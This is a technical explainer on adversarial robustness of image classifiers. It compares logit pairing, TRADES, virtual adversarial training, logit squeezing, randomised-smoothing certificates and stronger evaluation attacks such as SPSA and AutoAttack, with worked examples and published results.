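Suppose a cat picture has logits (4, 0, 0) for cat, dog and truck, so that p − y is about (−0.035, 0.018, 0.018). Moving the input along one direction lowers the cat logit by 1 per unit of distance. Moving it along a perpendicular direction raises the dog logit by 10 and lowers the truck logit by 10. These two changes have cancelling effects on the loss, so the gradient points entirely along the cat direction. The ALP penalty is then ε², while the worst pair would give 200ε². A multi-step attack from a random start can make the dog and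 truck logits unequal, so that their effects no longer cancel, and ALP therefore probably misses less in practice than this example suggests.

The narrower penalty isn't obviously worse, since for small ε the dog–truck direction is unlikely to change the prediction. But it assumes less than smoothness in every direction, and training has to find the vulnerable directions one attack at a time.

CLP penalises the total variance of the logits across the data and does not involve J. For two inputs drawn independently from the data, the average of ‖f(x) − f(x')‖² is 2 Σₖ Var(zₖ). If half the images are cats with logits (5, 2, −1) and half are trucks with logits (−1, 2, 5), the total variance is 9 + 0 + 9 = 18 and the average penalty is 36, even if the function is flat around every image. A logit of 0.1 · sin(1000x) has slopes of up to 100 but a variance of about 0.005, so CLP barely penalises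 it.

CLP therefore encourages a small spread of logits rather than local smoothness. It is close to logit squeezing, because the average squared size of the logits equals their total variance plus the squared size of their mean. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor lowers both penalties and reduces J, but it also reduces the margin by that factor, so the perturbation needed to change the prediction stays the same.

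### Virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) is the most explicit version of the smoothness prior. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, three years before ALP.

1. Compute the output probabilities for a clean input and hold them fixed.
2. Search an L2 ball for the perturbation that changes these probabilities most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.
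3. Add the divergence at that point to the training loss.

VAT uses no labels, so it avoids one of the difficulties with reading ALP as a prior and can also learn from unlabelled images. Gradient ascent cannot start at the clean input, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero there. Miyato and colleagues instead take a tiny random step, compute the gradient at that point and use its direction. Repeating this converges to the direction in which the divergence curves most sharply, though they found one iteration was enough. For small ε the penalty is about ½ε²λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence.

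Random perturbations of the same length as VAT's penalise the sum of the eigenvalues instead of the largest one. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the test error was 18.56% with random perturbations and 14.87% with VAT. Random perturbations also make the training updates noisier, which could have explained the gap, but VAT still did better on MNIST after averaging over nine random perturbations and tuning the penalty's strength. Concentrating the penalty on the most sensitive direction therefore seems to help in itself.

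These figures measure ordinary test error, which VAT was mainly designed to reduce. Kannan and colleagues also tried VAT as a defence on MNIST. They report, without giving numbers, that it improved on adversarial training but that ALP consistently did better. This comparison can't isolate the value of ALP's label-based search, because the two methods also differ in how they measure the gap between outputs.

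### Two classifiers with the same fit

We can use a small example to examine what pairing adds to adversarial training. Let the training inputs be (1, 0.1) in one class and (−1, −0.1) in the other, and let the logits be (w·x/2, −w·x/2). The weights A = (2, 0) use only the large coordinate, and the weights B = (0, 20) use only the small one. An L-infinity perturbation of size 0.2 can change w·x by up to 0.2(|w₁| + |w₂|), which is 0.4 for A and 4 for B.

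| | A = (2, 0) | B = (0, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on clean inputs | 2 | 2 |
| Clean cross-entropy | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Worst margin in the ball | 1.6 | −2 |
| Adversarial cross-entropy | 0.184 | 2.127 |
| Pairing penalty | 0.08 | 8 |

The clean loss is the same for both classifiers, while the pairing penalty is much lower for A. Adversarial cross-entropy is also lower for A, even though it does not compare a perturbed copy with its original. The example has only two classes with opposite logits, so the copy that maximises cross-entropy is also the one whose logits differ most from the clean ones.

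Pairing also limits the scale of the weights. For weights (w, 0) the worst margin is 0.8w, so adversarial cross-entropy keeps falling as w grows. Adding the pairing penalty, 0.02w², to the M-PGD loss with λ = 1 makes the best w about 3. This limit makes the classifier less confident but doesn't change its predictions.

Pairing also continues to change the weights when cross-entropy has almost no effect on them. With weights (20, 20), the worst margin is 14 and the adversarial cross-entropy is below one in a million, so its gradient does almost nothing to remove the unnecessary second weight. The pairing penalty is 32, and reducing it moves the weights towards (3, 0). The smallest perturbation that changes the class then rises from 0.55 to 1, so the classifier becomes more robust, but only to perturbations larger than those used in training.

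Adding weight decay to adversarial training would also have removed the second weight in this linear model. But Miyato and colleagues point out that in a deep network, the effect of shrinking one layer's parameters depends on the other layers' parameters, so weight decay gives little control over how sensitive the output is. A penalty on the logits acts on that sensitivity directly, at least along the perturbations the attack finds.

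## When agreement between pairs fixes the class over a region

Kannan and colleagues wanted sensible behaviour, which can be defined precisely as predicting the correct class at every point of the perturbation ball around x. Agreement between logits can guarantee this if any disagreement stays small compared with the margin.

### A condition on distance and margin

Let c be the correct class, j any other class, and d = f(x') − f(x) the change in the logits. At x', the lead of c over j equals its lead at x plus d_c − d_j. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, d_c − d_j is at least −√2 · ‖d‖₂. The lead at x is at least the margin m, so the lead at x' is at least

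m − √2 · ‖f(x') − f(x)‖₂

The margin at x' is positive whenever the logit distance between x and x' is below m/√2, where m is the margin at x. If the classifier gets x right and the distance stays below m/√2 for every x' in the ball, the predicted class is the same throughout the ball.

A larger threshold would not work, because if the correct logit falls by m/2 and the runner-up rises by m/2, the logits move by exactly m/√2 and the two classes tie. In other cases, the condition is stricter than necessary. When a perturbation changes the logits of the cat picture from (5, 2, −1) to (5, −1, 2), the distance is 4.24, twice the threshold of 2.12, and the prediction is still "cat".

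The table shows the condition applied to weights A and B from the two-weight example, with an L-infinity ball of radius 0.2, before and after multiplying all logits by 0.1. The safe radius is the perturbation size at which the condition stops holding.

| Classifier | Margin | Margin/√2 | Largest logit distance | Squared penalty | Safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 1 |
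| B = (0, 20) | 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 8 | 0.1 |
| A, logits × 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.028 | 0.0008 | 1 |
| B, logits × 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.1 |

A meets the condition and B does not. Shrinking the logits cuts each penalty a hundredfold but leaves the safe radius unchanged, because the margin shrinks along with the distance. The shrunken B has the same penalty as the original A, although a perturbation of 0.2 can change B's prediction but not A's. Whether a perturbation can change the prediction therefore depends on the distance relative to the margin. Cross-entropy discourages the shrinking, since it rises from 0.127 to 0.598 on the clean inputs, but a large enough λ can outweigh this.

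Training also minimises an average, while the condition applies to each image separately. Suppose every image has a margin of at least m, and the largest squared distance in the ball averages P over the images. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction 2P/m² of the images can violate the condition. With m = 2 and P = 0.08, this bound is 4%.

Pairing penalises any movement of the logits, even far below the threshold. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) object to a similar demand in adversarial training, arguing that a constant label does not require constant internal representations. On CIFAR-10, they weakened or removed the training perturbations for images very close to the decision boundary. Robustness hardly changed, and a suitably weakened perturbation improved clean accuracy. This fits the condition, because even a small logit movement can change the class of an image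 with almost no margin, and training is unlikely to fix its class over the whole ball around it.

### TRADES and the boundary error

The best-known method built on agreement within the ball is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived from a decomposition of the error:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

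Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but whose ball contains a point it assigns to another class. In the earlier example, the classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right and an attack changes its answer on 400 of those, so the natural error is 10% and the boundary error is at least 40%.

Their theorem covers two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and a single score f(x) whose sign gives the prediction. For any λ > 0,

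R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + E[ max over x' in the ball of φ(f(x) · f(x') / λ) ]

The left side is the robust error minus the lowest natural error any classifier could reach. The function φ is a loss used in place of counting errors, such as the hinge loss φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0). R_φ(f) is the average of φ(y · f(x)), R*_φ is its lowest possible value, and ψ is a function that depends on φ. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ.

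The last term bounds the boundary error. If some x' in the ball has a score of the opposite sign, the product f(x) · f(x') is negative and the hinge loss exceeds 1, so every image whose class can change adds more than 1 to the sum being averaged. Because the term contains no label, it also counts images that the classifier gets wrong, which can only loosen the bound.

A's score is 2 on a clean input of the positive class, and its lowest score in the ball is 1.6, so with λ = 1 the last term is φ(3.2) = 0. B's lowest score is −2, which makes the term φ(−4) = 5. Multiplying A's scores by 0.1 raises its term to 0.968, but the theorem holds for every λ, and choosing λ = 0.01 brings the term back to zero. The smaller scores still raise the accuracy term from 0 to 0.8.

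Zhang and colleagues also prove that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data distribution. For a network that separates the handwritten digits 1 and 3, they found that the two sides of the inequality differed by less than 0.007. However, they estimated both sides with a 20-step attack, so they did not check the true robust error.

With more than two classes, the method is a heuristic extension of the theorem. It minimises

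E[ cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · max over x' in the ball of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x')) ]

where p(x) is the vector of output probabilities, KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), and β takes the place of 1/λ. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the original paper puts the two probability vectors in the opposite order, while its released code uses the order given here.

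The TRADES penalty is close to that of virtual adversarial training (VAT), but it uses an L-infinity ball and ten attack steps, whereas VAT used an L2 ball and usually one step. Unlike ALP, TRADES searches for the point of greatest disagreement, so it does not overlook directions in which changes to the wrong classes cancel out in the cross-entropy. But KL divergence gives those changes little weight. Swapping dog and truck in the cat example produces a squared logit distance of 18 but a KL divergence of only 0.135. *THAT* (2021) argues that this weighting fails when there are many classes, because the classes with almost no probability together make up most of the penalty.

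The usual weight on CIFAR-10 is β = 6. With this weight, ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) and a 34-layer network, Zhang and colleagues measured 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Lowering β to 1 raised clean accuracy to 88.64% but reduced accuracy under attack to 49.14%. A 1,000-step attack lowered the β = 6 result only slightly, to 56.43%. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 47.04% under the 20-step attack.

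### Points the search misses and images outside the training set

The theorem uses the true maximum over the ball, but training uses only the point that the attack finds. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) attacked the TRADES network with MultiTargeted, a stronger attack than PGD with random restarts. The network's accuracy fell to 52.58%, while their own adversarially trained network of the same depth fell to 47.10%. TRADES kept its lead of about five points, but the 56% measured earlier was too high.

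Training with a weak search can fail completely. Suppose the margin varies along the attack direction as 2 · cos(2πt/ε), where t is the distance from the clean input. The margin is 2 at both t = 0 and t = ε, so an attack that always takes one step of length ε finds no disagreement, even though the margin is −2 at t = ε/2 and the predicted class is different there.

Something similar happens in real networks. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) study adversarial training with a single-step attack. Accuracy under multi-step attacks can collapse to nearly zero within one pass through the data, while accuracy under the single-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. One network they trained at 8/255 still did well under single steps of 6/255 but lost accuracy sharply under steps of 2/255. Varying the length of the training step prevented the collapse in their experiments.

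Even a perfect search would cover only the balls around training images. Uesato and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had nearly 100% accuracy under attack on its training images but 46% on test images. Its clean test accuracy was 87%, so the natural error was 13% and the boundary error was at least 41%. Most of the robust error on test images therefore came from images that the network classified correctly until they were perturbed.

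An agreement term needs no labels, so it can also be applied to unlabelled images. Uesato and colleagues kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and treated another 32,000 as unlabelled. They compared applying the KL agreement term directly to the unlabelled images with running adversarial training on pseudo-labels, which were the predictions of an ordinarily trained classifier. Accuracy under a 20-step attack was 32.5% with the 4,000 labelled images alone, 54.1% with both methods combined and 55.5% with all the true labels. The agreement term alone raised accuracy by 12.9 points, more than half of the gain from combining the methods.

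Robust accuracy fell by less than ten points when random errors affected half of the pseudo-labels. Uesato and colleagues conclude that the unlabelled images mainly train the network to keep its predictions stable, and that wrong labels still help with this if they are consistent.

Carmon and colleagues trained a network with the TRADES loss on all 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 500,000 pseudo-labelled images from a large web collection. Its accuracy under their strongest attack was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the original TRADES network, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. On photographs of house numbers, adding 531,000 images without labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, and using their true labels instead added only another 0.4 points.

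However, Carmon and colleagues also tried agreement without pseudo-labels, in an adaptation of VAT, and found only a limited benefit. Pseudo-labels gave 3 to 6 points higher accuracy. One possible reason, given the margin condition, is that agreement only reduces the logit distance, whereas cross-entropy on a pseudo-label also increases the margin. The agreement term may have helped more in the experiment with 4,000 labels because the starting point was much lower.

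The extra images also have to resemble the original ones. With all the CIFAR-10 labels and 200,000 web images, Uesato and colleagues reached 53.35% accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack. With 500,000 web images they reached only 48.99%, which they attribute to images from outside the ten classes. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), the same increase raised accuracy by 1.83 points. Much of the difference is probably due to how each group selected its images. Extra data cover more of the distribution, but they cannot show that any particular new image is safe.

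### Certificates from local slopes

A certificate does not depend on a search for the worst point. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derive one from the slopes of the logits around x. For a ball of radius R, let Lⱼ(R) be the largest value that ‖∇z_c − ∇zⱼ‖ takes anywhere in the ball. (For L2 perturbations this is the L2 norm of the gradient difference, and for L-infinity perturbations the sum of its absolute values.) The predicted class cannot change within distance

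α = max over R of min{ R, min over j ≠ c of (z_c − zⱼ) / Lⱼ(R) }

R appears inside the braces because the slope bound holds only up to distance R. A larger R covers more of the input space but may include steeper regions, so the best R balances the two. For linear classifiers the result is exact. A has a lead of 2 and an L-infinity slope of 2, which gives a radius of 1, while B has a slope of 20 and a radius of 0.1.

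Hein and Andriushchenko use a local slope because a good classifier is nearly flat within each class and steep between classes. A single bound for the whole input space would reflect only the steep parts. In their networks, the local bound gave certified radii up to eight times larger than the global bound did. They could compute it only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, because the computation grows rapidly with depth.

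They also turned the idea into a training penalty, the average of ‖∇z_l − ∇z_m‖² over all pairs of classes and all training images. This equals 2/K times ‖J‖²_F, averaged over the images, once the mean gradient of all K logits is subtracted from each logit's gradient. The penalty is therefore nearly the same as the one from pairing an image with a noisy copy, but it ignores changes common to all the logits, which cannot affect the class. It improved the certified radii on MNIST but not clearly on CIFAR-10. On a 32-layer network, the perturbation needed to change the class was two to three times as large as with weight decay and dropout. An attack found these perturbations, so their size is only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that would change the class.

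### Certificates from agreement under noise

Randomised smoothing produces certificates for deep networks by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the class that the underlying network predicts most often. If that class comes up with probability p > ½, a theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) guarantees that no L2 perturbation shorter than

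σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed prediction, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With σ = 0.5, agreement on 90% of noisy copies certifies a radius of 0.64, and agreement on 99% certifies 1.16.

Agreement among noisy copies thus leads directly to a proof that the smoothed classifier's class is fixed over a region. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, train for this agreement by adding a penalty to ordinary training on noisy images. The penalty is the cross-entropy between the network's average prediction over the noise and its prediction for each noisy copy. Two noisy copies per image are enough, and training takes about twice as long as with noise alone.

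| Dataset | σ | Certified L2 radius | Noise training | With consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0 | 76.6% | 75.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 42.2% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0 | 65.7% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 1 | 22.0% | 37.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0 | 57% | 54% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 1 | 37% | 41% |

The gains are large on CIFAR-10 and smaller on ImageNet, where the figures come from only 500 test images. The certified accuracies are lower bounds on robust accuracy, unlike accuracy under attack, though each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

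Comparing them with the TRADES results requires a change of norm. An L2 ball of radius 1.74 contains the whole L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image. At an L2 radius of 1.75, the CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5 and the consistency penalty had 21.0% certified accuracy, compared with 52.58% for TRADES under the MultiTargeted attack. Part of the difference arises because the L2 ball is much larger than the L-infinity ball inside it.

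The choice of pair mattered a great deal. Jeong and Shin also tested stability training, which pairs a clean image with a noisy copy and applies cross-entropy only to the clean one. It did not increase the average certified radius over plain noise training at any noise level. They suggest that it is unnecessarily hard to make the network perform well on both clean and noisy inputs, since the smoothed classifier uses only noisy ones. Carmon and colleagues had more success with stability training on a different network, certifying 58.6% of CIFAR-10 test images at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, and 63.8% after adding their unlabelled images.

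The form of the penalty also affects confidence. When Jeong and Shin replaced cross-entropy with KL divergence or squared distance, a large penalty weight often made the predicted probabilities nearly equal across classes. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the average prediction, so it also penalises uncertainty.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it, and computing each one in these experiments took 100,000 noisy copies of the image. The calculation does not need the correct label, so it can also be run on a new image when the classifier is in use. It then proves that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. In an MNIST experiment with a penalty weight of 40, the smoothed classifier often had the largest certifiable radius on every image, while its accuracy was no better than chance.

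## Whether the gains come from smoothness, smaller logits or failed attacks

Kannan and colleagues attributed ALP's higher accuracy under attack to logits that depend on meaningful features, but other mechanisms could produce the same gain. The pairing penalty may help mainly by shrinking the logits. If so, penalising large logits without pairing should bring much of the same gain. Or the pairing penalty may obstruct the attack and leave the classifier as vulnerable as before, in which case a stronger attack should remove the gain.

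### How pairing shrinks the logits

Let a be the logits of a clean image and b those of its perturbed copy. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, expand the squared penalty as

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2aᵀb

The terms ‖a‖² and ‖b‖² apply logit squeezing to each image separately, and only the inner product aᵀb depends on both images together. When the cat picture's logits change from (5, 2, −1) to (5, −1, 2), ‖a‖² and ‖b‖² are both 30 and aᵀb is 21, so the squared distance is 30 + 30 − 42 = 18.

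The expansion alone doesn't show that pairing favours small logits, because the inner product term lowers the penalty for large logits that point the same way. If the two logit vectors a and b are equal, the terms cancel at any size. Summers and Dinneen therefore add that the penalty grows with the square of any factor γ that all the logits share, so gradient descent on the penalty keeps reducing γ unless a and b are identical.

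They also consider what the penalty adds to adversarial training. A successful attack usually lowers the correct logit and raises the others. Pairing pulls the two images' logits back together, which raises the correct logit of the perturbed copy and lowers that of the clean image. But cross-entropy on the perturbed copy already raises its correct logit, usually much more strongly. Pairing's main added effect is therefore to make the prediction on the clean image less confident, much as label smoothing does.

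Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support this account. In an 18-layer network, the variance of the logits on clean test images was 8.31 after adversarial training and 4.02 after ALP, a drop of about 30% in standard deviation. Summers and Dinneen then added logit squeezing to adversarial training, without logit pairing. At the best strength, this achieved slightly more than half of ALP's improvement in accuracy under a ten-step attack. Adding squeezing to ALP lowered accuracy at every strength they tried. If ALP worked in some unrelated way, squeezing should have improved its accuracy too.

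That leaves almost half of the gain unexplained. To separate the two effects, they replaced the squared distance with

h(a, b) + β(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

where h is the cross-entropy between the two sets of output probabilities and β controls the size penalty independently. Under the ten-step attack, this version did 1.9 points better than ALP and 5.6 points better than adversarial training. Agreement therefore seems to contribute something of its own. But the new version changed both the measure of agreement and the strength of the size penalty, so it is unclear which change helped.

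### Small logits do not guarantee robustness

Shrinking all the logits by the same factor leaves the safe radius unchanged, as the scaling example showed, so smaller logits can help only if the slopes shrink even more. Shafahi and colleagues examine this with the ratio

(z_c − zⱼ) / ‖∇z_c − ∇zⱼ‖₁

which estimates the smallest L-infinity perturbation that lets class j overtake the correct class c. It resembles the certificate from local slopes, but it uses the slope only at the clean image and so proves nothing about the rest of the ball. Adversarial training reduced both the gap between the logits and the difference between their slopes, and it reduced the slopes much more. In these networks, small logits accompany robustness, but the flatter slopes explain it.

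Shafahi and colleagues then tried to get the same effect by shrinking the logits directly. On MNIST, a classifier trained with label smoothing alone had over 99% accuracy on clean images but 0% under a 40-step attack. Label smoothing had reduced the slopes, but the gaps between logits had collapsed too. When they also added Gaussian noise to the training images, the slopes fell sharply, and accuracy under the attack reached 84% after a long training run. Since training with noise is itself a smoothness penalty, the improvement can't be attributed to small logits alone.

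The same combination looked even better on CIFAR-10. A network trained with squeezing and noise had 90.5% clean accuracy and 52.3% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 45.8% under attack for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Nine random restarts lowered the 52.3% to 49.9%, and 1,000 steps lowered it to 40.9%. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their network is less robust than the adversarially trained one under such strong attacks. Their plots of the loss around eight images showed no sign of a distorted surface, but the 11-point drop with 1,000 steps suggests that the 20-step attack missed many errors.

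Summers and Dinneen found a clearer failure when they trained a CIFAR-10 network with label smoothing on clean images only. Its accuracy was 41.7% under 10 attack steps, 34.4% under 20 and 7.2% under 1,000. Their adversarially trained network lost less than one percentage point between 10 steps and 1,000. In one of their comparisons, label smoothing reduced the range of the logits from about 20 to about 1.2, so a network can have very small logits and still have almost no robustness.

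Bounding the logits by construction does not work reliably either. Cross-entropy tends to push logits towards infinity, so Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, first placed a hyperbolic tangent just before the softmax. The resulting networks had small logits but were still vulnerable, because training could push the inputs of the hyperbolic tangent towards infinity instead.

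They therefore designed a function that rises to about 1.2 when its input is about 2.4, then declines towards 1. Increasing the input beyond the peak lowers the output, so the values before and after the function both stay small during training. The function also reduced the average operator norm of the convolutional layers (a measure of how much a layer can amplify a change) from 19.6 to 11.2, which fits the view that slopes matter more than logit size.

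Kanai and colleagues tested several such methods with Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't stop it. The table shows the accuracy of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

| Training images | No logit constraint | Squeezing | Label smoothing | Bounded function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
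| Clean only | 0.3% | 20.1% | 27.6% | 31.7% |
| Perturbed | 54.5% | 55.4% | 55.6% | 53.8% |

Kanai and colleagues conclude that constraining the logits does more than mask gradients. This is plausible, but the figures are upper bounds from a random search limited to 5,000 queries per image. When they trained on perturbed images, the constraints changed accuracy by at most about one point, and they trained only one network per setting. They also say it is still unclear why small logits should help.

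More recently, Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) took the opposite approach in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, rewarding a network for widening the gap between the probability of the correct class and those of the other classes. They apply the reward only to perturbed copies that the network already classifies correctly, and report that it improves both standard adversarial training and TRADES under AutoAttack. If low confidence were the source of robustness, this reward should reduce robustness. But probabilities level off near 0 and 1, so the reward doesn't necessarily produce very large logits.

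### Stronger attacks on paired models

The best-known case of a failed attack is the released ImageNet model, whose accuracy under a stronger attack was 0.6% rather than the claimed 27.9%. Engstrom and colleagues first ran the ALP team's published evaluation code with 100 steps instead of the default 20, which lowered accuracy considerably. Their own attack, run for up to 1,000 steps, produced the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images, and an untargeted version reduced accuracy to 0.1%. An ordinarily trained network also had about 0% accuracy at this radius, so the main difference was that the attack took longer to succeed against ALP.

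The released model was trained with targeted attacks and with cross-entropy on clean images only, which may partly explain the failure. Mosbach and colleagues later confirmed that training with untargeted attacks gave higher robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images.

Mosbach and colleagues also trained their own networks with each of the penalties, which avoids the ALP team's objection that its published figures came from other, unreleased models. The table compares a short attack from one starting point with the strongest one they ran, which took 200 steps from each of 10,000 starts on MNIST and 400 steps from each of 100 starts on CIFAR-10. The attack radius was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. "Mixed" training uses equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, and "full" training uses only perturbed images.

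| Training | MNIST, short | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, short | CIFAR-10, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| ALP, cross-entropy on clean images only | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Mixed | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Mixed with ALP | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Full | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
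| Full with ALP | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

Failed attacks account for nearly all of the apparent robustness of CLP and squeezing. Restarts were only part of the reason stronger attacks succeeded. On MNIST, 200 larger steps from a single start already cut the squeezed network's accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%.

The results for ALP are less clear. On CIFAR-10, ALP alone kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for mixed adversarial training. ALP therefore got 34 more of the 1,000 test images right, a difference unlikely to be due to which images were chosen. But a classifier that gave every image the same label would be right on 10% of them under any attack, so none of these networks was usefully robust at such a large radius.

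Adding ALP to full adversarial training brought no gain on either dataset, although it had appeared to help on both under the short attack. Results were similar on Tiny ImageNet under targeted attacks. ALP raised accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5% with mixed training, but only from 16.3% to 16.5% with full training, where it also lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. ALP may therefore help mixed training mainly by giving the perturbed copies more weight. If it led the network to learn meaningful features that adversarial training misses, it should have helped full training too.

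### Why a bumpy loss surface matters

Engstrom et al. and Mosbach et al. both plotted the loss around individual images and found bumpy surfaces. Around some images, the ALP model's loss was also unusually low very close to the original. A gradient attack can stop at a minor peak on a bumpy surface, and the bumps are also evidence against the logits being smooth.

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits has a length of at most √2, so

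|L(x') − L(x)| ≤ √2 · ‖f(x') − f(x)‖₂

where L(x) is the loss at x with its label held fixed. If the logits barely move anywhere in the ball, the loss must be nearly flat there too. With ten classes, a loss above log 10, or about 2.30, means that the correct class has a probability below 0.1, so some other class must be ahead. For the loss to rise from 0.05 to 2.30, the logits have to move by at least 1.59. Mosbach and colleagues attacked single MNIST images from 10,000 starts, and for some images only a few starts reached a loss this high. The logits of these CLP-trained networks therefore did change substantially inside the ball, in places that most runs missed.

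ALP permits this because the pairing penalty is also low when bumps stop the training attack early.

Suppose the loss along some direction exceeds its value at the clean image by

0.1t + 0.05 · sin(2πt)

where t is the size of the perturbation in units of 1/255. At t = 16 the loss has risen by 1.6. But the small ripple makes the surface slope downwards for about 40% of every unit, and an attack that takes very small steps from the clean image stops near t = 0.3, where the loss has risen by only 0.08. The pairing penalty at that point can be tiny. Larger steps or other starting points can get past the dips, which is why they made such a difference to the measured accuracy.

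Local linearity regularisation, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2019, penalises such bumps directly. It measures how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction made at the clean image:

γ(x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δᵀ∇L(x)|

Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of γ(x) and a multiple of |δᵀ∇L(x)|, where δ is the perturbation at which the loss departs most from its linear approximation at x. The γ term makes the loss surface straight, and the slope term makes it flat. Both are needed because a straight surface can still be steep. By the definition of γ, the loss at any point x + δ in the ball is at most L(x) + |δᵀ∇L(x)| + γ(x).

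In the ripple example, the slope at the clean image predicts a rise of 6.6 at t = 16, but the actual rise is 1.6, and this error of 5.0 produces a large penalty. The error never decreases as t grows, so the ripple that traps an attack on the loss does not create false peaks for a search that maximises the error. In a real network, the search can still miss the largest error, and the bound holds only for the true maximum.

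### What remains under a gradient-free attack

Summers and Dinneen tested their CIFAR-10 networks with 1,000 steps of PGD and with SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). SPSA estimates which way the loss rises without using the network's gradient. It compares the loss at pairs of points displaced in opposite random directions and averages many such comparisons. Because the points are some distance apart, small ripples in the loss affect this estimate less than they affect an exact gradient.

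| Training | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| ALP | 74.0% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Decoupled penalty, label smoothing and mixup | 68.5% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |
| Label smoothing alone | 86.9% | 34.4% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

A gradient-free attack did better than PGD against ALP, although it has less information and should normally do worse. This suggests some gradient masking that even 1,000 PGD steps had not revealed. ALP's lead over adversarial training shrank from 3.1 points to 0.7. Summers and Dinneen conclude that ALP probably masks gradients to some extent but also provides a real gain.

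The evidence for that gain is weak. The SPSA test used only 1,000 images, so a lead of 0.7 points is seven images, and each percentage has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The combined method has a larger lead of 2.5 points, but its clean accuracy is 7.3 points lower. It also uses label smoothing and mixup, so the lead is hard to attribute to pairing.

SPSA also misses errors. On MNIST, the squeezed network of Mosbach and colleagues kept 54.1% accuracy under SPSA but only 5.0% under PGD with 10,000 starts. High accuracy under a single run of SPSA therefore does not rule out gradient masking. In these tests, the gain from pairing on CIFAR-10 is between zero and about three points, and is largest over mixed adversarial training. A gain of this size is compatible with some extra smoothness, but gives little support to the stronger claim that pairing makes the logits depend on meaningful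 features.

### AutoAttack and current robust accuracy

These results show why one attack with fixed settings is a poor test. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks with different weaknesses, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy. It adjusts its own step size, cutting it when progress stalls and continuing from the best point found.
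- APGD-DLR uses the same search with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) as its loss.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class.
- Square Attack uses random search and no gradients.

The DLR loss is designed not to depend on the scale of the logits. For a correctly classified image, it is the negative of the margin divided by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits. It is −1/3 for both (2, 1, −1) and (20, 10, −10). Multiplying a network's logits by a constant therefore doesn't weaken an attack that uses this loss. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* omits FAB from its evaluation because FAB was much less effective than the other attacks on the models tested.

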